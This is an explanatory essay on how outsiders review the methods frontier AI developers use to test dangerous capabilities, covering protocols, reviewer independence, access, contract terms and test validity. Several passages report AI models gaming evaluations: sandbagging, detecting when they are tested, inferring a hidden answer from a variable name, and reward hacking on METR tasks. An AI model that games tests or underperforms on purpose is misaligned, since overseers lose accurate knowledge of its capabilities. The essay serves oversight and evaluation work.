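# Outside vetting of AI capability evaluation methods: how it is done and why frontier developers rarely seek it

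## Dangerous-capability tests and the kinds of outside scrutiny they receive

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, run these tests on their own models and use the results to decide what to release and with which safeguards. The company that designs the test also wants to sell the product, so governments, customers and researchers have reason to want a second opinion. Outsiders can test the model themselves. They can also examine how the developer tested it, which is called methodology review. People often call both "external testing", although a developer can have one without the other.

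### From a test result to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes three common ways to test for dangerous capabilities. The simplest compares a new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks (standard sets of questions), the developer infers that it adds no new biological danger. A bottleneck assessment tests one skill that experts believe is a key obstacle for attackers, such as laboratory technique. In a threat simulation, people work through a harmless imitation of a long part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the developer compares how often each group succeeds. Developers use the more demanding methods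 when comparison with an older model is no longer enough to judge the risk.

These results affect a developer's decisions only through its safety framework, a published policy that names the capabilities it tests for and commits it to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a certain level, called the capability threshold. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and counted twelve, nine of them with capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during its development.

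GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, went through this sequence in 2026. Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model in the summer because it had triggered the company's safety protocols. The company then gathered more evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) describes expert-led testing in which the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI released it within days. The company's system cards, which it publishes with each model to report tests and safeguards, are also organized around these thresholds. The *GPT-6.2 System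 Card* (2026), for example, has one group of biological tests for the High threshold and another for Critical.

The choice of safeguards for a model depends on the test result. A false negative, in which the test misses a capability the model has, leads the developer to release a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a harmless one.

### The parts of an evaluation protocol

An evaluation protocol is the full plan of the choices behind a score. Its parts, in order, are the threat model, the threshold, the tasks, the model version, the elicitation, the scoring, the human baseline and the decision rule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for what developers should publish about their chemical and biological tests, covers much the same elements. It illustrates its 28 criteria with sample text about invented tests. One of these tests, on working out why a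 laboratory experiment failed, is a convenient example because its questions can be harmless.

A threat model describes who might do harm, by what steps and with what resources. In the sample, the threat is a small group with about $15,000 in total, whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and whose main obstacle is skilled laboratory work. An AI model would give such a group dangerous help if it offered doctorate-level advice on laboratory technique in a form a beginner could use, so that is the capability threshold the developer has to watch for.

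The tasks are a proxy for the dangerous activity. Each question describes an experiment, and the model has to find what went wrong. No question needs to mention an organism that anyone has used as a weapon. How good the proxy is is a matter of judgment. McCaslin and colleagues' imaginary developer defends it by citing experts who consider troubleshooting a necessary step for an attacker, but admits that roughly 30 per cent of the questions concern techniques that would help little in most kinds of misuse.

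The developer then has to choose which version of the model to test. It usually has unfinished snapshots, the version with safeguards that customers will get, and perhaps a helpful-only model, trained to answer every request. The customer version may refuse many of the questions, and its low score would then reflect the refusals. Elicitation is the effort to get the most out of the chosen version through the wording of prompts, tools such as web search, extra training and repeated attempts. It can raise scores considerably. A model might score 40 per cent on the laboratory questions from a single bare prompt and 65 per cent with a search tool and several tries.

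Multiple-choice questions are simple to score because they need only an answer key. Free-text answers need graders, either people or another AI model, and somebody has to check that the graders agree. The format of a question also affects what a score means. McCaslin and colleagues mention that when OpenAI tested its o3 model, it changed ProtocolQA, a public benchmark of laboratory questions, from multiple choice to open answers to make it harder and more realistic. The change may well have improved the test, but a reader who did not know about it would compare o3's score with scores from the multiple-choice version.

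A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, against which the model's score can be compared. In the sample, beginners with undergraduate training get 60 per cent, and the decision rule uses that score as its threshold. A model that scores below 60 per cent very probably lacks the dangerous capability, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work, and a model that does worse than a beginner on the questions can hardly coach one in the laboratory. A score of 60 per cent or more is only weak evidence of danger, so the developer must test further. The developer should fix this rule before running the test, since otherwise it could choose a threshold to suit its release schedule. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want model reports to state whether the rule was set before the test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer reporting scheme,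 includes a similar question about whether decision criteria were set beforehand.

### What "external testing" can mean

Outside scrutiny of frontier models is growing, but the terms for it are not always used consistently. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as people "who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them", which treats evaluation and auditing as the same job. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. It defines an evaluation as measuring or analysing properties of a model or of the organisation behind it, verification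 as confirming whether a particular claim is true, and an audit as a qualified party's systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give others assurance.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts outside work into three kinds by function. Confirmation checks the developer's own assessment by replicating it, reviewing its methodology or conducting a "holistic review" of the reasoning that leads from results to a safety conclusion. Robustness work examines the model in a different way, through either the assessor's own tests or deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Supplementation provides expertise or staff that the developer lacks, and is hardly a check at all. Three months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) listed independent evaluations, methodology reviews and probing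 by subject-matter experts. These mostly fit the Forum's scheme, with independent evaluations under robustness and methodology reviews under confirmation. Expert probing fits less well, but is probably closest to supplementation because the experts' ratings go into the company's own assessment.

In an independent evaluation, the outsider uses its own tasks and methods. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside organisations early versions of the model, and those working on biology and cybersecurity could test it with and without its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a private evaluator. Such work shows whether someone using different methods finds the same thing, and it can reveal dangers the developer didn't think to look for. But the outsider need not examine the developer's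 protocol, so if the results differ, it may be unclear whose test was at fault. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outside evaluators' methods also vary in quality.

Replication in the narrow sense means rerunning the developer's own test with the same prompts and scoring. More loosely, the word also covers an outsider's own test of the same capability. Assessors seldom repeat everything, and according to the Forum they concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can expose errors in the original set-up, bias in the scoring, and results that shift when someone rewords a prompt, but it needs a nearly identical model and very full records. Developers can also check outsiders' findings. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that outside organisations sent Anthropic summaries of their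 first findings so that the company could reproduce them. Replication does not show whether a test was worth running, since repeating a quiz on general microbiology does not make it a test of anything more specific.

Expert probing relies on judgment. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology specialists try their own scenarios on a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help someone like themselves, compared with a novice. The specialists bring practical knowledge that a fixed set of questions lacks. However, they can only make an informed guess about what a novice could do with the model's advice, and the exercise does not examine the developer's other tests.

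OpenAI distinguishes probing from red teaming, in which testers try to break particular safeguards. A red team might look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing a forbidden request so that the model complies. Finding one proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that it can't, because the result depends on the testers' skill and patience. Neither result shows how capable the underlying model is. The term "red teaming" is also used loosely, and the Forum's April 2025 report lists expert-led red teaming as a way to measure capability.

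A compliance audit compares a company's conduct with its obligations under its own policy or the law. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that will require large frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028. An auditor can establish that the developer ran every test its framework prescribes, on time and on the right model, but the developer can pass even if the framework prescribes a poor test. Brundage and colleagues want to address this by letting auditors define metrics and criteria themselves "rather than simply validating companies' preselected approaches".

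In a methodology review, outsiders examine the test protocol and may not need to test the model at all. They judge whether the test would have found the capability if it were there, which the other forms of review don't address. The Frontier Model Forum has reviewers check whether the tasks measure something that leads to harm, which situations and kinds of user they leave out, and whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusion. In "capture the flag" exercises, for example, a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden string of text, and reviewers would ask whether success reflects real offensive ability or a knack for puzzles. The Forum assigns the step from results to a safety conclusion to a separate holistic review. OpenAI includes that step in methodology reviews, which it describes as ones that "assess how we evaluate and interpret risk", including the decision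 rule. It chose this form for its gpt-oss models because few outsiders had the equipment and skill to repeat the tests.

Replication catches problems that a methodology review misses, such as a bug in the test software or a fault that appears only during the run, because even a well-written plan will not reveal them. One organisation can do both kinds of work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its own evaluations of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, separately from its reviews of developers' risk assessments.

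### Why a second test does not replace a look at the method

If an independent tester reaches the same result as the developer, a review of the method can be nearly unnecessary, but only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose each test misses a dangerous capability one time in five. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in twenty-five. If they fail for the same reason, the chance that both miss it stays at one in five.

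Low scores from a developer and an outside evaluator can seem to corroborate each other when both have the same cause, and shared causes are easy to find. Both might use written questions about laboratory work when what beginners lack is manual skill. Both might test a version of the model that refuses to answer. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a low score can come from refusals or from "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by the model, as well as from a real lack of ability. A model that can tell when it is being tested poses the same problem for every evaluator, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how such a model would behave when nobody is watching.

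A single score can also look sound when it isn't. The model that got 40 per cent on the laboratory questions scored below the beginners' baseline of 60, and the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Under the rule the developer fixed in advance, the model lacks the capability. But the 40 per cent came from one bare prompt, and the same model scores above the baseline with a search tool and a few more attempts. Better reporting would help readers notice this, though McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a developer can fully meet their standard while reporting a highly flawed test, because the standard covers only what the developer discloses. Developers often disclose too little for anyone to judge a test. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding.

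## Setting up a review: timing, reviewers, access and contract terms

A model may score low because the developer tested it with only a single bare prompt. Reviewers can find this problem only if they see how the developer ran the test, and the developer can correct it only if the reviewers find it in time. Both depend on what the two sides agree beforehand about when the review happens, who does it, what the reviewers may read and what they may publish.

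### Timing

Advice is easiest to follow before the tests. If reviewers read the plan for a set of laboratory questions and notice that the model will get one attempt and no search tool, the developer only has to change a line in the plan. Once the developer has a reassuring score and a launch date, acting on the same advice means running the test again, with a real chance that the model crosses the threshold and the launch is delayed. Reviewers are also freer to criticize a borderline method before the tests, since it probably looks more acceptable once they know it gave the answer everybody hoped for. The clear advantage of a review after the tests is that reviewers can read what the model actually did and catch faults that appeared only during the run.

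Drug regulation has a well-developed form of advance review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a company request a Special Protocol Assessment for certain studies, chiefly the large final trials meant to prove that a drug works. According to the agency's 2018 guidance, *Special Protocol Assessment*, the company should submit the full trial protocol, the statistical analysis plan and specific questions, such as whether the FDA accepts the chosen measure of success, at least 90 days before the trial begins. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days. If it objects, the company can revise the protocol and resubmit it.

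An agreement binds both sides, within limits. Once the trial has begun, US law allows changes only if the company agrees in writing or the head of the FDA's reviewing division decides that a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug's safety or effectiveness, has since emerged. The agreement covers only the design points that the FDA accepted, and it does not promise approval. In 2013, the FDA rescinded its agreement with the drug company Amarin on a trial of a purified fish-oil drug. The drug had lowered patients' triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, but large studies of other drugs had meanwhile cast doubt on whether lowering triglycerides prevents heart attacks.

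A similar agreement would suit dangerous-capability tests. The developer would agree in advance on its decision rule for the laboratory questions, so it could not explain away an unwelcome score later. Either side could reopen the rule if new research showed, for example, that beginners do well in a real laboratory with help from models that fail those questions.

Drug trials and model evaluations differ in speed. A drug remains the same molecule through years of trials, whereas a frontier model can change from week to week, and its developer may add tools shortly before release. Forty-five days, a short time in a trial that lasts years, is a long time in the final preparation of a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet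 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also warn that a model may change so much within 20 business days that the tested version differs too much from the released one. Another difference is that the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, while a private reviewer has no such power over a model. The developer's promise therefore binds it only as far as a contract or a public commitment does.

Much of a protocol doesn't depend on the model, though. Reviewers can examine the threat model, the questions, the scoring, the human baseline and the decision rule months before there is a model to test. They can't approve the exact snapshot or prompts that early, but they can approve a rule for choosing them. The protocol might commit the developer to testing the last snapshot before release and a helpful-only version of it, with every tool that customers will get and a fixed number of days for elicitation. A new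 snapshot would then need another review only if the developer departed from the rule or the model gained an ability that the protocol had not allowed for.

There is some evidence from psychology that reviewing a study's methods in advance changes its results. Journals that publish Registered Reports send a study's question and methods to peer reviewers before the researchers collect their data. If the plan passes, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the results, and the reviewers later check that the researchers followed the plan and drew conclusions that fit the data. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology with the first in each of 152 randomly sampled ordinary articles. The data supported the hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary articles and 44 per cent of the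 Registered Reports. The timing of review may not explain the whole gap, because many of the Registered Reports repeated earlier experiments and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt. But the data supported the hypothesis in only about half of the Registered Reports that were original studies, so repeated experiments do not account for most of the gap.

For an AI developer, the convenient result is that the model lacks the dangerous capability. If advance review works as it seems to in psychology, it should lead to more findings of danger, but that extrapolates from a field with different pressures. Registered Reports also work best when the data don't exist yet, whereas a developer tests snapshots of its model throughout training. By the time it sends out a plan, it may know roughly what the finished model will score and could propose a threshold just above that. Reviewers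 can guard against this by asking for every earlier run on the same tasks, and by treating a threshold chosen after those runs as one chosen after the result. The developer may also produce an improved version of the model between the plan's approval and the experiment, a problem psychologists don't usually have with their participants.

In a Registered Report, reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and look again once it is finished. That second look is worth copying for AI tests, where reviewers could spend most of their time on the plan and return briefly to check the logs. The reviewers of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests started early enough for the company to change its final procedure. If a developer brings reviewers in too late, readers can usually tell from the published review, because the recommendations all concern the next model or the decision rule is undated.

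### Reviewers

Few people can judge a whole protocol alone. Someone with years of laboratory experience can tell whether a question resembles the problems a beginner would face, but may not object if the model is tested with only a single bare prompt. A machine-learning engineer would object to the prompt but might not notice that a third of the questions concern techniques an attacker would never need. The team also needs a statistician, preferably one who has run studies with human participants, because developers can spoil a human baseline by recruiting the wrong people or giving them poor instructions. For cyber tests, it needs someone who knows how real attackers work. If the team lacks one of these skills, the report tends to neglect that area. For example, it may discuss confidence intervals at length without considering whether the questions matter.

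There is little settled guidance on reviewers' qualifications. In June 2026, the European Union's AI Office asked experts for their views through the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), and it has since published a workshop report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks for both independence and expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations can go wrong.

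Independence has received more attention. Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve organisations. The Forum's standard for outside evaluations, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. It bars the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

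In September 2026 the Forum added an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It concerns evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, but most of its conditions suit method reviewers equally well:

- The developer should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment or reward may depend on the findings. The evaluators keep full editorial control.
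- The developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them report where they disagree with each other and with its staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
- The developer must not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, and their funding should be secure even then.
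- Evaluators should have the access that the developer's own senior staff have for comparable work.

The conditions on funding are perhaps the hardest to meet. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in credits for using its models, though some decline. It never makes payment depend on the result. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses models for biological risks, asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no funding for other engagements. It discloses in every public report which arrangement applied. These rules stop a developer from buying a particular finding, but they don't address a reviewer's interest in future contracts. A reviewer that earns much of its income from one developer, or whose research depends on early access to that developer's models, may expect to lose that income or access if its report is harsh, even if nobody says so.

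One remedy is to separate the choice of reviewer from the payment. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial capital. Reviewers would depend less on any one company, though they would still depend on the industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body handle accreditation and funding, on the grounds that companies currently select their own outside assessors.

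*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests rotating reviewers between assessments and requiring a cooling-off period before a reviewer takes a job with the developer or one of its competitors. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and financial auditors have similar rules. With rotation, each new reviewer has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning, and a small field may not have enough qualified people.

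The independence of existing evaluators is disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the Forum's members receive funding from the same charities, which are linked to the effective altruism movement, and exchange staff with the AI industry. The chief executive of one organisation he examines used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he looks for weaknesses in AEF-1 itself.

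One gap Bak-Coleman finds in AEF-1 is that its conflict-of-interest question covers only people who work on the evaluation and "simultaneously" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points out that when METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026, the answer on the form was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. He learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which the form's question was too narrow to require.

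Another weak point in AEF-1 is its treatment of competitors. It forbids the developer under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but requires only disclosure if a rival owns a stake in the evaluator. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which count ties to a maker of competing products as relevant. Under those rules, a panel member with such a tie can join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations.

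These cases show that AEF-1's questions are too narrow. They don't show that any evaluator softened a finding, which a tie alone can't establish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reasonably call a blanket ban on people with past connections to developers impractical, since so few others have the expertise. But the shortage of experts doesn't justify asking them fewer questions. Covering the past four years, pending job offers and competitors' stakes would add perhaps a page to the form. Under a rule like the heart associations', a virologist who discloses a conflict could explain the virology while others write the opinion.

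An outsider can rarely tell from a single report that the developer chose a compliant reviewer. It becomes easier over several releases if the same organisation reviews every model and never publicly disagrees with the developer.

### Access

Unlike an outside tester, who mainly needs the model, a method reviewer mainly needs documents. These include the dated protocol and its earlier drafts, the tasks with their answer keys, and the instructions to the graders. The reviewer also needs complete transcripts of every prompt, tool call and answer, which can show, for example, that a model failed because its search tool was down. A list of all the runs, including discarded ones, shows whether the developer reported a typical score or picked a favorable one. For the human baseline, the reviewer needs the participants' individual scores and an account of how the developer recruited them. The reviewer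 should also get the memo explaining how the results led to the release decision, and be able to question the people who ran the tests and those who made the decision.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues propose access levels for outsiders who run their own tests. Each level combines three things: access to the model, information about it and the time evaluators have. Their table leaves out some kinds of information, such as details of the training data and safeguards.

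| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about the developer's own tests | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access: put questions to it and read its answers and written reasoning, including with a helpful-only version and with safety filters switched off | Assertions about the tests, such as whether any results conflicted | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box access: also train it further on their own data, and see how probable it considered each word | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days |
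| AL3 | White-box access: also inspect and alter the calculations inside it | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Greater access at the higher levels makes a false negative less likely. Further training can bring out an ability that prompts alone do not. Evaluators can use the model's output probabilities to estimate how often it would give a certain answer without asking it hundreds of times. Direct inspection may reveal behaviour that no question would have provoked. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or when the release decision depends on the evaluation. In January 2026 they considered AL2 clearly within reach of frontier companies. They knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, one whose developer keeps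 its inner workings private.

These combinations don't suit a methodology review, because the reviewer needs the full reports and transcripts of AL3 but only the model access of AL1, or none. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues do allow a company to mix levels, but one of their suggestions is that a company worried about its intellectual property could offer deeper access to the model and disclose less information. That may suit an independent evaluation, but it would make a methodology review impossible.

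A developer's assertions are no substitute for access to its tests. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues use this case to illustrate the minimal level of disclosure. METR may have learned something useful about its own test, but the attestation gave it no way to examine OpenAI's.

A little model access still helps, because a reviewer can put a few dozen of the developer's questions to the same snapshot and check that the transcripts are typical. The reviewer also needs time to read. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues observe that additional information is worth less to evaluators who have too little time to use it. Method reviewers can find this time more easily than testers, because they can do most of their reading before the model is finished.

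Some of the material is itself dangerous. Transcripts from a biological test may name particular pathogens, and those from a cyber test may describe a working way around a safeguard. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest that developers remove sensitive details that are not central to the result, and share the riskiest reports only with outsiders who have strong security. They also suggest measures used in other industries, including reading rooms on the company's premises, accounts that expire automatically, and logs of who opened which file. Removing details works poorly for the test tasks themselves, because a reviewer who can't see the questions can't tell whether they measure the danger. It is better to let one or two vetted specialists read everything on site and report to the rest of the team in general terms.

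For publication, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency as the default. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of this work describes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators state a test's purpose and method but withhold hazardous data. Who decides what is hazardous also matters, because a developer could use the label to hide embarrassing information. SecureBio decides this itself, using a published classification of biological hazards or consulting academics, civil society and governments.

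Reviewers may have secrets too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that current arrangements protect evaluators' information particularly badly. If a reviewer checks the developer's questions against a private set and the developer sees that set, it can train its next model on the private questions, making them useless. SecureBio therefore keeps some tasks entirely to itself and compares scores on them with scores on the tasks it has shared. It also withholds solutions to its other private tasks and gives companies only summary figures, so they can't tell which questions their model got wrong.

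Reviewers with too little access often write sentences that begin "the developer informed us", or criticise only what was already in the system card. SecureBio says in its public report when it considers its access insufficient. A method reviewer should do the same and name the documents it asked for and did not get.

### Contract terms

The contract determines whether anyone outside the company learns what the reviewers found. OpenAI's illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, published in November 2025, show in detail how such terms work.

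One excerpt lets the assessor (the "Supplier") use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, provided that it does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without OpenAI's prior written consent and that it submits the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the quoted clause does not limit the review to those grounds.

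The contract defines confidential information very broadly. It covers the contract's own terms, the assessor's work product, outputs of unreleased models (including unreleased versions and snapshots), and anything the assessor learns about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research. The usual exceptions apply to information that is already public, that the assessor already had, or that it properly received from someone else.

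Another excerpt, apparently from an agreement with researchers, is less restrictive. Its confidentiality duties end two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets. It also exempts results in non-commercial research publications if OpenAI has approved them in writing or if they come from the publicly released version of its technology. If a law or court order compels disclosure, the recipient may comply but must try to limit what is disclosed and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

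These terms restrict method reviewers more than people who test models. Someone who tests the public version of a model can use the exemption for released technology. A method reviewer works with internal plans and with transcripts from snapshots and helpful-only versions, which the public may never get, so the exemption covers very little of this material even after the model is released. The reviewer's opinion is work product and therefore confidential. It may be publishable two years later if no trade secret is involved, but the developer will long since have made the decision it concerned. Because the contract is also confidential, the reviewer would need permission to tell readers about the conditions it worked under.

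OpenAI does grant approval. It lists reports by METR and Irregular on GPT-5 and by Apollo Research on o1, all published after OpenAI reviewed them. This list doesn't show how often OpenAI refused, or how often an assessor left out a paragraph it expected OpenAI to refuse. The excerpts are also a year old, and OpenAI has published newer principles for outside assessments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) links to them.

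The main alternative to an approval clause is to let the developer redact the report, but only on listed grounds and within a deadline. The report then comes out even if the developer does nothing, whereas under an approval clause it would stay unpublished. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. SecureBio lets developers point out confidential business information before publication but does not let them remove unfavourable findings.

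Suppose a reviewer writes that a model's score of 40 per cent understates what it can do because the developer gave it one attempt and no search tool. An approval clause means the developer can withhold the entire sentence. If the developer has only a narrow redaction right, it might remove the name of an unreleased tool but would have to leave the criticism in.

Redactions are hardest to handle when they affect evidence. A developer's best elicitation technique, for example, may be both a genuine trade secret and the thing the reviewer criticises. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that reviewers state whether a redaction affects their conclusions, as SecureBio already does, so that readers at least know when something important is missing. Practice has been mixed. METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and their report discusses the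 significance of the redactions. But according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, four developers supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, but even that report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

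The reviewer keeps editorial control, choosing the methods and writing the analysis, while the developer may correct errors of fact and make narrow redactions. If they still disagree, the report can include both views. SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

The contract should also settle how much to publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues distinguish four options: nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report with evidence. Publishing less may persuade a reluctant developer to take part. But a bare statement can mislead, because readers may assume the result was good. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns more generally that a badly designed system of outside assessment could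 protect AI companies more than people. A summary is better than a bare statement, but it leaves out many of the reviewers' reasons, which are most of the value of a methodology review.

Some developers may want an exit clause, which lets them block publication of the findings as long as the review's purpose and dates become public. Charnock, Williams and colleagues think this makes it easier for developers to take part but hides the adverse findings that the public most needs. An exit clause would be more defensible in a first trial than in a review that the developer cites to support a release.

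Reviewers need legal protection too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a promise that the developer won't sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. The agreement should also preserve any whistleblower rights reviewers have and set out what happens if a court demands their notes. Without such terms, a cautious reviewer may test less or soften a conclusion in ways that readers of the report wouldn't notice.

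Publication can take weeks, and a reviewer may discover a serious flaw a few days before launch. The contract therefore needs an escalation procedure that says who must be told about the flaw and what happens if that person does nothing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues found no formal escalation procedure in METR's public account of its first assignment inside Anthropic, in March 2026, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings. They recommend that a senior employee who is responsible for safety be formally accountable for the response. That employee may have reasons to play a problem down, or may lack the authority to delay a release, so serious or unresolved concerns should go on to the board or another oversight body. The developer should also publish which of the reviewer's recommendations it will adopt, with a plan for carrying them out, and explain why it rejects any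 important ones.

A methodology review can have a specific trigger for escalation. If the reviewers conclude that a test could not have detected the capability, and the developer still plans to rely on that test, the matter goes to the board before the release. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would also escalate particularly serious concerns to a government body if the company failed to resolve them. The reviewers would send that body a largely unredacted report, using a threshold for escalation set in the initial agreement.

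## Checking that the tests measure the danger

Reviewers who have the protocol and the transcripts should first ask whether the developer's conclusion would follow if every score were accurate. Often it wouldn't. A model might know the answers to only 40 per cent of a set of laboratory questions and still be able to coach a beginner, because the questions were about the wrong techniques. Reviewers can then check whether the scores are accurate, which depends on elicitation, baselines and statistics.

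### Three kinds of validity

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind strongly. It scored the sequences without making the DNA, using another AI model, BPNet, to predict how well each one would bind. OpenAI retired the test in September 2026, partly because it expected that a good score would increasingly mean that a model had learned to copy BPNet's mistakes.

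A test has internal validity if its score comes from the ability in question and not from a fault in the set-up. Another test that OpenAI retired at the same time gave the model five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target. The number of binders was meant to be hidden from the model, but OpenAI's staff read the transcripts and found that some unfinished versions had inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that contained "single_true". If only the exact answer counts, a random guess among all the possible combinations is right about 3 per cent of the time, while a guess made knowing that there is a single binder is right 20 per cent of the time. OpenAI's threshold for concern was 30 per cent.

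Models can also get credit by exploiting a shortcut in the task or the scoring, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a case from METR's work on GPT-5.4. METR measures how long a task a model can complete, based on the time the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but this fell to about 6 hours after people read the transcripts and threw out the successes that came from shortcuts.

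External validity means that the result holds outside the test, with other users, other tools and real equipment. Test questions can be well chosen and free of leaks but still poorly predict what a beginner could do at a laboratory bench. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for internal and external validity. A reviewer following the Code would still have to check construct validity, because a test can have both and still measure the wrong skill.

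### From the threat model to the threshold

A threat model usually contains several routes to harm, each with multiple steps. A developer can show that an AI model is dangerous by finding one route on which the model enables an attacker to complete every step, but showing that it isn't dangerous requires finding, on every route, at least one step that stays too hard even with the model's help. A test of one bottleneck can therefore rule out only the routes that pass through it.

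The reviewer should ask who could still do serious harm with a model that falls just short of the threshold. In biology, OpenAI places a model at the High level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It places a model at the Critical level if the model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. A model that helped trained biologists recreate a known pathogen, but was no use to novices, would meet neither definition as worded. Such a model is plausible because trained biologists already have the hands-on skill that novices lack.

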